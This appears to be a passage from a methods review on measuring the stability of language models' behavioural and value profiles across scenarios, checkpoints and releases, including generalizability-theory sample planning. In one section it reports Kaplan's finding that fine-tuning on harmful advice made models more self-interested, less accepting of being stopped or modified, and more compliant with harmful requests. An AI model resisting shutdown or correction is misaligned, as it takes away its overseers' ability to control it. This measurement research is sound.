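In the largest of these studies, models did real work instead of answering questions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, gathered 345,667 published records of AI agents at work on tasks such as fixing software, searching the web and dealing with customers. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 records from 80 models. They measured 318 features of each record, of which 211 described what the agent did, such as how often a planning step followed an evaluation, and 107 described its language, such as how often it wrote "we".

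The researchers subtracted the average effect of each kind of task and of each harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They then ran three tests in turn on each feature.

| Test | What it compares | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Random halves of a model's records on the same kind of task | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | The models' scores on one kind of task and on another | 0.30 | 118 |
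| Separation of models | Variation between models as a share of all variation | 0.10 | 79 |

The first threshold is a common convention for reliability. The second comes from research on people, where correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceed 0.30. To meet it, a feature has to be about as consistent in models as traits are in people. The researchers chose the third partly because most features had values near zero. At a correlation of 0.30, one task predicts another only weakly, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over 12 equally informative tasks would have a reliability of 0.84.

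Language features carried over better than action features. Of the 107 language features, 48 (45%) passed all three tests, compared with 31 of the 211 action features (15%). Part of this difference may come from the labelling. A language model labelled the actions, and a person also labelled 56 of the steps. On those steps, the two agreed only modestly beyond chance (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement).

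Zhao and colleagues also repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, and mostly selected the same features, so the selection doesn't depend on any single kind of task. But they didn't use the remaining tasks to predict how the models would behave in the one left out, which would have been a stricter test.

This is a test of traits, since it checks whether models keep the same order on one feature from task to task. The researchers removed the task averages and compared models on one feature at a time, so the shared pattern can't inflate the result. But a feature can fail this test even if each model has a stable situation profile. If one model plans unusually often in software tasks and unusually rarely in research, and another does the reverse, planning fails the second test however reliably each model repeats its pattern.

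The 61 features that passed the first test and failed the second are therefore good places to look for signatures. Suppose each score consists of a model's general level, its particular response to the task, and noise. If a feature has a stability of at least 0.70 and a consistency below 0.30, then less than 0.30/0.70, or 43%, of its repeatable variation comes from general level. The rest, more than 57%, depends on the combination of model and task. Some of this may come from the harness, because models often used different ones, and some from the particular problems in each benchmark, because the same problems can appear in both halves.

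### Different ways of measuring the same values

A new context can also change the format in which a model responds. Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing collections and presented each in several ways. The models rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, wrote their own answers, and chose between their own earlier answer and the prepared ones. The study covered 35 versions of open models, but many, particularly base models, gave too few usable replies for some comparisons.

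For a situation involving a divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between responses in pairs, a different response won all of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan.

To compare the methods more generally, the researchers used another model to score the texts for ten values, then correlated each model's ranking of the values under one method with its ranking under another.

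| Methods compared | Models | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

Ratings and choices are more likely to agree with each other because both apply to the same prepared texts and so use the same value scores. Each free answer is a new text that needs its own scores, and the main scoring method detected no values in 47% of free answers. The lower correlations for free answers therefore reflect weak scoring as well as any real change in what the models favour.

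These are value profiles too, and the table doesn't correct for an order of values that the models share. The researchers made a different correction. For each situation, they compared the values in a model's free answer with those in its ratings of the same situation, and then with those in its ratings of a random situation from the same collection. The matching pairs were more similar by a median of only 0.07, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Most of the agreement between ratings and free answers thus comes from values that a model favours in nearly every situation, and other models may favour the same ones. The 0.07 difference is provisional, because no model had enough scored answers in all four collections to meet the standard the researchers set.

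The four collections also work as separate scenario sets, though their writers didn't start from the same definitions. The leading value in the free answers was benevolence in a collection of social situations, security in dilemmas about AI risk and in short moral choices, and conformity in everyday dilemmas. These results are averages over the models, so they show how the common pattern changes but not how any single model's profile does.

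A simpler result did hold up in every collection. All 17 models with usable data tended to choose the response they had rated higher. For the ten that met all the researchers' criteria, the median rate was about 73%, compared with 50% by chance. This result compares the models' ratings directly with their choices, so it doesn't depend on the value scores. It is evidence that a preference between two particular responses survives a change of method, which is a narrower claim than that the whole profile is stable.

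*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaires with a measure closer to ordinary use. The researchers took 104 real requests for information or advice, each with five prepared responses. Earlier work had linked many of these responses to particular values and traits, using ratings from 681 people. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of eight open models would give each response to the request. For example, a model whose most probable responses express benevolence gets a high benevolence score without describing itself.

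| Comparison | Ten values | Five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The short questionnaires are condensed versions of the long ones, which raises the figures in the first row. Closely related items like these can make a profile look stable.

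The figures for personality traits are also imprecise. With only five traits, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over eight independent models would have a standard error of about 0.18. The averages of 0.26 and 0.11 are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, and individual results ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The results for values give firmer evidence of a weak positive relationship.

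The evidence for the gap between the first row and the others is stronger. Longer texts are usually less probable, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted the probabilities for response length. They also checked whether questionnaires and responses to everyday requests are unrelated. Among people, the two were related, since participants' questionnaire profiles helped predict which responses they identified with.

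Again, these are value and trait profiles, and the correlations compare raw rankings without removing what the models share. Any order the models share would tend to raise the agreement between the two questionnaires. It could also lower the agreement between methods if that order differed by method. There is some sign of this, since all eight models ranked power higher and hedonism lower when measured by response probabilities than on the long questionnaire.

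### Two readings of a low correlation

Suppose a researcher has written two well-matched sets of scenarios, collected enough runs and removed the normative pattern, but the distinctive profiles still barely correlate. The model may have no stable disposition of this kind, and its rates may differ between classes only because of which scenarios happened to be in them. Or it may respond consistently to a different feature from the one she used to group the situations.

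The second can happen when the model responds to the topic and not the user's distress, as in the earlier example of medical claims. Suppose a model corrects 30% of false medical claims and 70% of all others, whatever the user's mood. In the first set, six of the eight distress scenarios are medical, so the measured rate is 40%. In the second set, only two are, and the rate is 60%, so the response to distress looks unstable. If the researcher sorts the same scenarios by topic, she gets 30% for medical claims and 70% for the others in both sets.

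To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher can start with single scenarios. If a scenario's rate stays far from its class average when she runs it again, the model is responding reliably to something in it. If the scenarios in a class hardly differ beyond chance, she has no basis for regrouping them. Reliable differences are necessary for the second explanation but don't prove it, because the model may be reacting to details that never form a useful class. She also has to find a feature that accounts for the differences in one set of scenarios and check whether it predicts the rates in the other. If she tries many features, she needs a third set, since one of them will probably fit the first two by luck.

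The published results are consistent with both readings. Zhao and colleagues grouped their records by kind of task, such as science or office work, which is similar to the grouping by place and activity that Mischel and Shoda warned against. But to illustrate their traits, they compare how three models react when a build step fails because a compiler is missing. A step can fail in almost any kind of task, so if models differ in how they react to failure, grouping records by "the last step has just failed" might give a stable profile where grouping by "science" and "office" doesn't.

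The same applies to the four collections in *STONIC*. Security may lead in the dilemmas about AI risk because those situations put safety at stake, not because the models' values are unstable. To test this directly, one could sort all 5,144 situations by what is at stake and then compare each model's distinctive choices across collections.

A researcher can always blame a failed replication on how she grouped the situations and try another grouping, so she needs to decide in advance when to stop. If she tries several plausible groupings, choosing each on one set of scenarios and testing it on another, and finds no recurring pattern, the simpler conclusion is that the model has no signature worth reporting for that behaviour, at least in the situations she sampled.

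## Does the profile persist across checkpoints and model versions?

Even if a profile carries over to new scenarios, it describes only one set of weights, and developers keep changing the weights. A developer who has trained a model to correct false claims needs to know whether the next round of training will preserve that behaviour, both with distressed users and in casual chat. To find out, a researcher measures the profiles of two checkpoints or versions and compares them. The conclusions she can draw depend on how the two are related.

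### Four kinds of comparison

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show about a trained value |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run | Some further training | When the pattern appears and whether later training disturbs it |
| The same recipe with different random seeds | The starting weights, the order of the data, or both | Whether the recipe reliably produces the pattern |
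| A base model and its tuned version | All of the post-training | What that training changed as a whole |
| Successive commercial releases | Possibly everything, including the software around the model | Whether users will meet the same pattern |

Neighbouring checkpoints give the cleanest comparison, but their weights may barely differ, so similar profiles are weak evidence that a value would persist through longer training.

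Base models are harder to measure than their tuned versions. Kovač and colleagues found them less stable, and many of the base models in *STONIC* gave too few usable replies. A low correlation between a base model and its tuned version may therefore come from noise in the base model's profile.

Comparing the profiles of two commercial releases doesn't show whether a value survived training. If the profiles are similar, the developer may have trained the second model from scratch and instilled the value again. If they differ, the new release may have different hidden instructions or a new safety filter.

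None of the studies below measures a situation profile at two checkpoints or in two versions. They track opinions by topic, answers to test questions, or average traits, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### Telling change from measurement error

Suppose the distinctive profiles of two checkpoints correlate at 0.60. To interpret this, the researcher needs to measure each checkpoint twice. If the two measurements of the old checkpoint correlate at 0.75 and those of the new one at 0.80, the expected correlation between the checkpoints would be only √(0.75 × 0.80) = 0.77 even if their true profiles had the same shape. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling corrects it for noise and gives 0.60/√0.60, which is coincidentally also 0.77. The true profiles are probably similar but not identical, though she needs a confidence interval to be sure.

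The repeat measurement has to vary the same things as the comparison. In the earlier example with eight scenarios per class, repeating the same prompts gave a correlation of about 0.92, while a new scenario set gave 0.62. If she tests both checkpoints on the same prompts, the right ceiling is 0.92. Using 0.62 would give an unchanged model a corrected correlation of 0.92/0.62 = 1.48, which is impossible. If she gives the new checkpoint new scenarios but keeps 0.92 as the ceiling, an unchanged model would get 0.62/0.92 = 0.67, and she might blame the update for a difference between scenario sets.

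A correlation doesn't show how large the change is. For that, she can subtract the average squared distance between repeat measurements from the squared distance between the checkpoints:

D²(change) = D²(old, new) − ½[D²(old, old′) + D²(new, new′)],

where old′ and new′ are the second measurements. If the errors are independent, the noise cancels on average. The result can be slightly negative by chance when little has changed.

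*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a useful way to make this kind of correction. Each language model played 100 invented people. In each role, it completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, learned of a life event such as a promotion or divorce, wrote a reflection on it, and completed the questionnaire again. The researchers also had each persona answer the questionnaire twice in separate conversations with no event, and they subtracted this retest change from the change after an event. The study changed the context, not the weights, so its results don't show whether anything persists across checkpoints.

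| Model | Average change on retest | Average change after an event and reflection | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.036 (0.026 to 0.047) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.065 (0.047 to 0.084) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.042 | 0.134 | 0.092 (0.078 to 0.106) |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.028 | 0.237 | 0.209 (0.186 to 0.231) |

Changes are measured in points on a five-point scale. Grok 4.3 changed more than Mistral Large 3 after an event, but less once each model's retest change is subtracted. All eight models tested changed more after an event than on a retest.

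For checkpoints, the method needs two adjustments. One is to average squared changes, because the absolute changes that Wang and colleagues averaged don't subtract cleanly. Suppose every persona's score truly rises by 0.10 and the retest noise has a standard deviation of 0.08. The average absolute change will be about 0.064 on retest and 0.108 after the event, so subtraction gives only 0.044. Subtracting the average squared changes gives 0.0164 − 0.0064 = 0.01, and the square root is the correct 0.10.

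The retest should also match the main comparison in everything except the change under study. After an event, the models answered in a longer conversation that included their own reflection, written at a temperature of 0.7. The retest lacked this extra conversation, so some of the excess may come from it and not from the event. A reflection on an uneventful day would have been a better baseline. For the same reason, a researcher who tests a new checkpoint in June should remeasure the old one in June too, with the same software and judge model.

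### Which part of the profile changed?

Once the change clearly exceeds the noise, the researcher can split it into elevation, normative shape and distinctive shape. Let Δ_k be the change in the rate for class k, and n_k the normative profile minus its own mean. Then

Δ_k = Δ̄ + βn_k + u_k.

Here Δ̄ is the change in elevation. The slope β, from a regression of the changes on n_k, measures the change in how strongly the model follows the common pattern. The remainder u_k is the change in distinctive shape. Unlike double centring, this decomposition separates a weaker response to situations from an unusual one.

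Suppose an update changes Model A's rates as follows.

| | Casual chat | Claimed expertise | Distress | Operator asks for agreeableness | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| After | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Total change | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Elevation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.010 |
| Normative shape | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
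| Distinctive shape | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.045 |

Model A's average falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, but three quarters of the squared change is in the profile's distinctive shape. The model used to correct experts more often than distressed users, and now it corrects distressed users more often.

With 100 independent replies per class before and after, noise alone would contribute up to about 0.005 to elevation, 0.005 to normative shape and 0.010 to distinctive shape. So there is no evidence that normative shape changed and only weak evidence that elevation did, but the change in distinctive shape is hard to explain by chance.

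Open-weight models make a good fixed reference panel because the researcher can keep copies that no provider can update. Any error in the fixed normative profile cancels when she subtracts one distinctive profile from the other. When she splits the change into normative and distinctive shape, the error affects only how much of the change is assigned to each.

### How opinions change during post-training

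Post-training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages. They asked successive checkpoints 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

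Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its rate of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, most of it in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The shifts matched the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up stances its developers didn't intend.

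Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on standard data then changes little, but their results vary by topic and algorithm. The table shows how much the rate of supportive answers rose with three common algorithms.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

An increase of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 from fine-tuning on Alpaca, which the researchers treat as substantial. The increases from PPO and SimPO also differ between topics, so they would change the shape of a profile as well as its level. Without a second training run, we can't tell whether these differences would recur.

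The researchers also report that the changes came early in this stage. They measured how long a stance took to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A stance that barely changes will be inside that interval almost from the start, so when the change is small, a short time is weak evidence that it came early.

The training data matter too. The team created preference pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. The team attributes the difference to PPO's penalty for moving away from the earlier model. So whether preference optimisation preserves a value may depend on the dataset and algorithm.

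The rate of neutral answers on each topic could serve as a situation profile, with each topic as a situation class. Bhatia and colleagues analysed each topic separately and did not test whether the pattern across topics persisted. Their data are public, so a researcher could correlate the profiles of successive checkpoints and compare models trained on different datasets.

### Training the same model again

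Does repeating the same training with a different random seed produce the same profile? Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in small base models in *PolyPythias*. They extended an existing collection to ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had its own starting weights and data order.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable training runs of the largest model. But models trained from different seeds often gave different answers to the same question. On two of the tests, agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

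Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias between the models. A researcher could check by splitting each test in half. If the ten seeds rank in the same order on both halves, the seeds do differ.

These models are much smaller than commercial assistants and have had no post-training, so the results don't show whether a trained value recurs across seeds. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments come closer, since the harmful conditional rule appeared in averages over several fine-tuning runs, but an average doesn't show how much the runs differed.

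Repeated training is also needed, in addition to repeated measurement, to tell whether a change in the training recipe caused a change in the profile. Suppose a developer adds new data, retrains the model, and finds that its distinctive value for distress has risen by 0.10. If this is well above the measurement error, the new model does behave differently. But if runs of the old recipe with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.08 on this value, two such runs would typically differ by about 0.11, so the developer has no good evidence that the new data caused the change.

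### Changes that an average or a setting can hide

Kaplan (2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*) tested a measurement method by causing changes of known strength. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. He then asked whether the models would expand their own resources, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests. Two samples from the same model correctly showed no difference, and the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. A finding of no change is more convincing if the method has detected a known change of the size that matters.

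Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single average over all the questions would not have shown this. In a preliminary test of seven behaviours, the average also stayed the same while two behaviours shifted clearly. Kaplan chose those two for the main study after seeing these results, so he wrote new questions for them. Each of his profiles covers several behaviours rather than one behaviour in several situations.

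One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when 75% of its training advice was harmful, and it behaved differently only at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Researchers should therefore compare versions at the same reasoning setting, ideally both with reasoning on and with it off. Otherwise, if a provider shortens the default reasoning in a new release, the measured profile could change even if the weights did not.

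### Successive commercial releases

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compared 40 traits across several releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered 500 real user prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with GPT-4o's, for example deciding which was more polite. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent difference from GPT-4o.

For each trait, the researchers took the largest difference between any two releases in a family. Across the 40 traits, this difference averaged 0.26 for three ChatGPT models, 0.13 for the Gemini models and 0.13 for the Claude models. For example, the verbosity score was 0.23 for GPT-5-Chat, −0.85 for GPT-5.1-Chat and −0.58 for GPT-5.3-Chat.

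The largest difference is above zero even when nothing has changed, because it compares the highest and lowest estimates. For a trait with a typical confidence interval of ±0.05, noise alone would produce a largest difference of about 0.04 among three models and 0.05 among four. Noise therefore can't explain why the ChatGPT figure is twice the others. But the Claude series has three Sonnet models followed by an Opus model, so it combines a change of version with a change of product line.

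Some of the shifts depend on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash's politeness scores fell from 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.18 for Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell only from −0.22 to −0.42. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. These figures suggest that the biases sometimes change, perhaps because a new release changes the style of the answers and the judge reacts differently to the new style. On verbosity, the two graders gave similar scores to all three ChatGPT models.

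The study also provides little evidence about how stable the models' values are. The score for agreeing with a user who is factually wrong stayed within 0.01 of zero for all three ChatGPT models, but this is partly because the trait rarely matters in ordinary prompts. In a larger sample from the same conversation source, the grader could choose between the two answers on this trait in only 5% of cases. A model could therefore become much more likely to leave a distressed user's mistake uncorrected with little change in its score. Detecting such a change would require scenarios in which users are wrong, sorted by situation class.

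### Unannounced changes

A provider can also change a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Several research teams have developed ways to detect such changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers requested a single token each time and looked for shifts in its probability. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services that run open-weight models. The changes remain unconfirmed because the two providers whose replies the paper describes would not give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explains that a provider can alter a deployed model in many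 ways, even when its original weights are public. These include further training, a new system prompt, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

If a service doesn't return probabilities, a researcher can compare samples of text instead. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether linguistic features, such as word choice, have the same distribution in samples from different dates.

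These methods can show that a service has changed, but not whether a model now treats distressed users differently. In a profile study, they are mainly useful for dating possible changes. If a detector finds a shift between April and June, the researcher should not pool replies from the two months as repeat runs of one model. She should measure the profile again, because a small change in token probabilities may not affect it.

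## How should a stability study be designed and its samples allocated?

Runs, wordings and scenarios each add variation to a measured profile. Because a researcher can make only a limited number of calls to a model, she has to choose between giving each model a few scenarios many times and giving it many scenarios a few times. She can use generalizability theory to make this choice before collecting most of the data. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and two colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book.

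The researcher first runs a generalizability study, in which she varies each source of error and estimates how much variance it contributes. She then uses those estimates in a decision study to predict the reliability of designs she hasn't run.

The researcher first has to choose the object of measurement, meaning the differences that count as signal. For a signature, this is the model-by-situation interaction, with variance σ²_c. Runs are nested within paraphrases, paraphrases within scenarios, and scenarios within situation classes. The classes stay the same when she repeats the study, but the scenarios are a sample and can be replaced. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tests in the same way, with two fixed types of task and different tasks within each type.

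The generalizability coefficient adds a paraphrase term to the earlier formula for two scenario sets:

G = σ²_c / [σ²_c + σ²_d/n_i + σ²_w/(n_i·n_p) + σ²_e/(n_i·n_p·n_r)].

Here n_i is the number of scenarios per class, n_p the number of wordings per scenario and n_r the number of runs per wording. The new variance, σ²_w, comes from models' peculiar responses to particular wordings. As before, σ²_d is the scenario variance and σ²_e the run variance.

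### Dividing a hundred calls

Suppose a researcher has a budget of 100 calls per cell (one model in one situation class). In a first study, she estimated a signal variance of 0.010, a scenario variance of 0.020, a paraphrase variance of 0.010 and a run variance of 0.150. These figures are invented. The run variance is the variance of a single yes-or-no reply when the rate of yes replies is about 0.82 or 0.18.

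| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Runs of each wording | Scenario error | Paraphrase error | Run error | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.85 |

The run error is the same in every row because each design averages over 100 replies. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for comparisons between judge models. Adding a scenario reduces all three kinds of error, adding a wording reduces two, and adding a run reduces only one. With two scenarios, even unlimited runs would raise the coefficient only to 0.40.

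Going from 50 scenarios to 100 helps very little, and with only one run per scenario, the researcher couldn't distinguish a model's response to a scenario from chance variation. A sensible minimum is therefore two runs per scenario.

Real data support spreading the calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, under various budgets. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design chosen by a decision study. In that design, calls went first to more questions, which accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated accuracy, and then to new wordings once the questions ran out. At larger budgets, its error fell to half that of a design with one wording and one run per question. These results are for average accuracy,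 though, and the best division of calls for a signature could be different.

### When more runs are the better purchase

The table assumes that only calls cost money. If people write and check the scenarios, a scenario can cost far more than a call. Let C be the cost of preparing one scenario and c the cost of running it once on every model. With one wording per scenario, the most economical number of runs is

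n_r = √[(C/c) · σ²_e/(σ²_d + σ²_w)].

Suppose a scenario costs $10 to prepare, the study has ten models, and a call costs $0.005, the average that Żatuchin (2026) assumes for three commercial models in *The Dice Roll Method*. Preparation then costs $1 per model, so C/c is 200 and the best number of runs is about 32. For each class, the researcher could reach a coefficient of 0.80 with 42 scenarios and two runs of each, for about $424, or with 14 scenarios and 32 runs of each, for about $162. Grading costs would reduce the advantage of extra runs.

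Adding runs is also more useful than adding scenarios if the researcher only wants to compare two checkpoints on one fixed set of prompts. The prompts are then not a sample from a larger population, so run noise is the main remaining error. The same applies if a developer needs the rate on one particular scenario, perhaps because it resembles a real complaint.

Giving every scenario the same number of runs is simpler and safer than giving more runs to scenarios where replies vary more. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes the unequal approach, with a short pilot followed by samples in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. But a small pilot estimates these standard deviations poorly. If a model's true rate on a scenario is 0.90, five pilot replies will all be the same about 59% of the time, and the scenario would then get no further runs.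 *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of error made such allocations worse than equal ones. The potential gain is also small for yes-or-no replies. If half the scenarios have a rate of 0.50 and half a rate of 0.90, a perfect allocation reduces the run variance by only about 6%.

### What one wording per scenario leaves unknown

If each scenario has only one wording, the researcher can't tell whether a model responded to the situation or to the phrasing. In the example, she would get a combined variance of 0.030 without knowing that 0.020 comes from scenarios and 0.010 from wordings. She could use that figure to predict the reliability of other designs with one wording per scenario, but not to predict whether a second wording would help. She also couldn't tell whether a signature that fails in a new scenario set depended on the phrasing.

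The same problem arises at any level with only one observation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) has one essay score for each combination of writer, task and two parts of the scoring software, so it treats the four-way interaction and pure error as one residual.

Two or three wordings of each scenario are usually enough, because the researcher can pool the estimate over dozens of scenarios. The estimate is much less precise when the whole study has only three wordings. Zhu simulated studies in which a judge model graded answers under three phrasings of its instructions, and the coefficient ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90% of simulations. Repeated runs could not have replaced the different phrasings, because a bad judge can also give the same scores every time. In an earlier pilot, the judge gave identical scores in both runs, which made the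 coefficient 1.000 regardless of whether the scores were any good.

### What recent studies took as their signal

The same coefficient can measure different quantities in two studies if their objects of measurement differ. Żatuchin analysed how many brands language models name when users ask for recommendations, using the combination of a model and a prompt as the object of measurement. For 250 distinct questions put to three models, the coefficient with five runs was 0.96. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, put to a Gemini model, it was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52.

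The difference comes mostly from the prompts. Some of the 250 questions lead any model to name many brands and others lead it to name few, and all of that variation counts as signal. The 0.96 therefore shows that answers differ reliably from question to question, but not that any model has a signature.

Żatuchin's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 10 to 12 for a study meant to confirm a finding. He withdrew them after discovering that they rested on the output of a synthetic data generator. The corrected version recommends a pilot of about ten runs, followed by the formula

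n = 4 × (variance between runs / variance between cells),

which gives the number of runs for a coefficient of 0.80. For the 250 questions one run is enough. For the five gift questions the formula gives 56, but the bootstrap interval runs from 19 to infinity, so the data don't settle the number.

He also tested the method on three datasets that other teams had collected. In 37 of 39 comparisons, variances from the first ten runs predicted the reliability of averages in the same data to within 0.05. In one dataset, the prediction held for averages of up to 50 runs. This is good evidence that a decision study can predict the benefit of more runs, but it doesn't test predictions about new scenarios.

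Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching, using three prompting strategies. They measured how far each rating was from an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. Their object of measurement was the pairing of a rated aspect with a transcript, because they wanted to find the errors that models share. They treated differences between models as noise, but those differences are the signal in a study of signatures.

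The coefficient for the shared error was 0.66, although this error made up only about 4% of the variance. Averaging over 48 combinations of model and prompt had removed most of the rest. The paper also reports an absolute coefficient of 0.73, which counts shifts in overall level as error too. An absolute coefficient can't exceed a relative one for the same object, but this one is higher because its signal also includes differences between aspects and between transcripts.

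*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) comes closest to measuring a signature. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or having free time, in five formats and five times each. The signal was the interaction between model and outcome, so a preference order shared by all the models didn't count. The coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the runs would raise it to 0.378, whereas doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

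That last figure is a long extrapolation from five overlapping formats. Two gave almost the same results (a correlation of 0.99), and another two correlated at 0.86. The coefficient is also low partly because the models were similar. The raw profiles of the five models in the final analysis correlated at 0.62 to 0.95, which left few distinctive differences to measure.

### Preparing the scenarios and the panel

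In a study of signatures, the researcher first writes down the behaviour, the situation classes and what counts as showing the behaviour. If the behaviour is correcting false claims, for example, she has to decide whether "you may want to double-check that" counts as a correction. Five to ten situation classes are better than three or four, because correlations over only a few points are very imprecise.

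Next, two people write separate scenario sets from the same definitions, and other readers check the paraphrases before anyone sees a tested model's reply. The researcher then fixes the reference panel's models (preferably open-weight), their versions, and the weight each developer gets. She runs the panel on every prompt in both sets.

The preparation should include a check that the scenarios measure the intended behaviour. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly registered a plan to test six models on four safety benchmarks, and later realised that the items meant to measure sycophancy didn't test a safety property. He added a different benchmark and kept the original items as a control. Having a few people read a sample of the scenarios might catch this kind of mistake, which registering a plan doesn't prevent.

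### The pilot and the sample sizes

The pilot should vary everything that the main study will average over. With ten models, five classes, ten scenarios per class, two wordings per scenario and five runs per wording, it takes 5,000 calls, or about $25 at the price above. It will also show whether replies get cut off, whether models refuse, and whether some scenarios have rates too close to 0 or 1 to distinguish the models.

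The pilot should include at least two judge models. When Messing had three judges grade replies to prompts from a safety benchmark, differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. A judge's misreading of one model's style needs a separate error term, because adding judges reduces this error but adding runs does not necessarily do so.

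From the pilot's variances, she can solve the formula for the number of scenarios. For a coefficient of 0.80 with one wording per scenario, each set needs

n_i = 4 × (σ²_d + σ²_w + σ²_e/n_r) / σ²_c

scenarios per class. In the example, this is 42 with two runs or 24 with five. But the signal variance is usually the least certain of the estimates. If it were 0.005 instead of 0.010, the study would need twice as many scenarios, so it's worth repeating the calculation with a pessimistic value.

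An estimated variance can also come out negative, and researchers usually set it to zero. This happened for four of Hung's 15 outcomes. He rightly points out that such a zero means the design can't separate the signal from noise, not that the signal is absent. If the pilot gives a zero for σ²_c, the formula has no solution, and the researcher needs a larger pilot or different classes.

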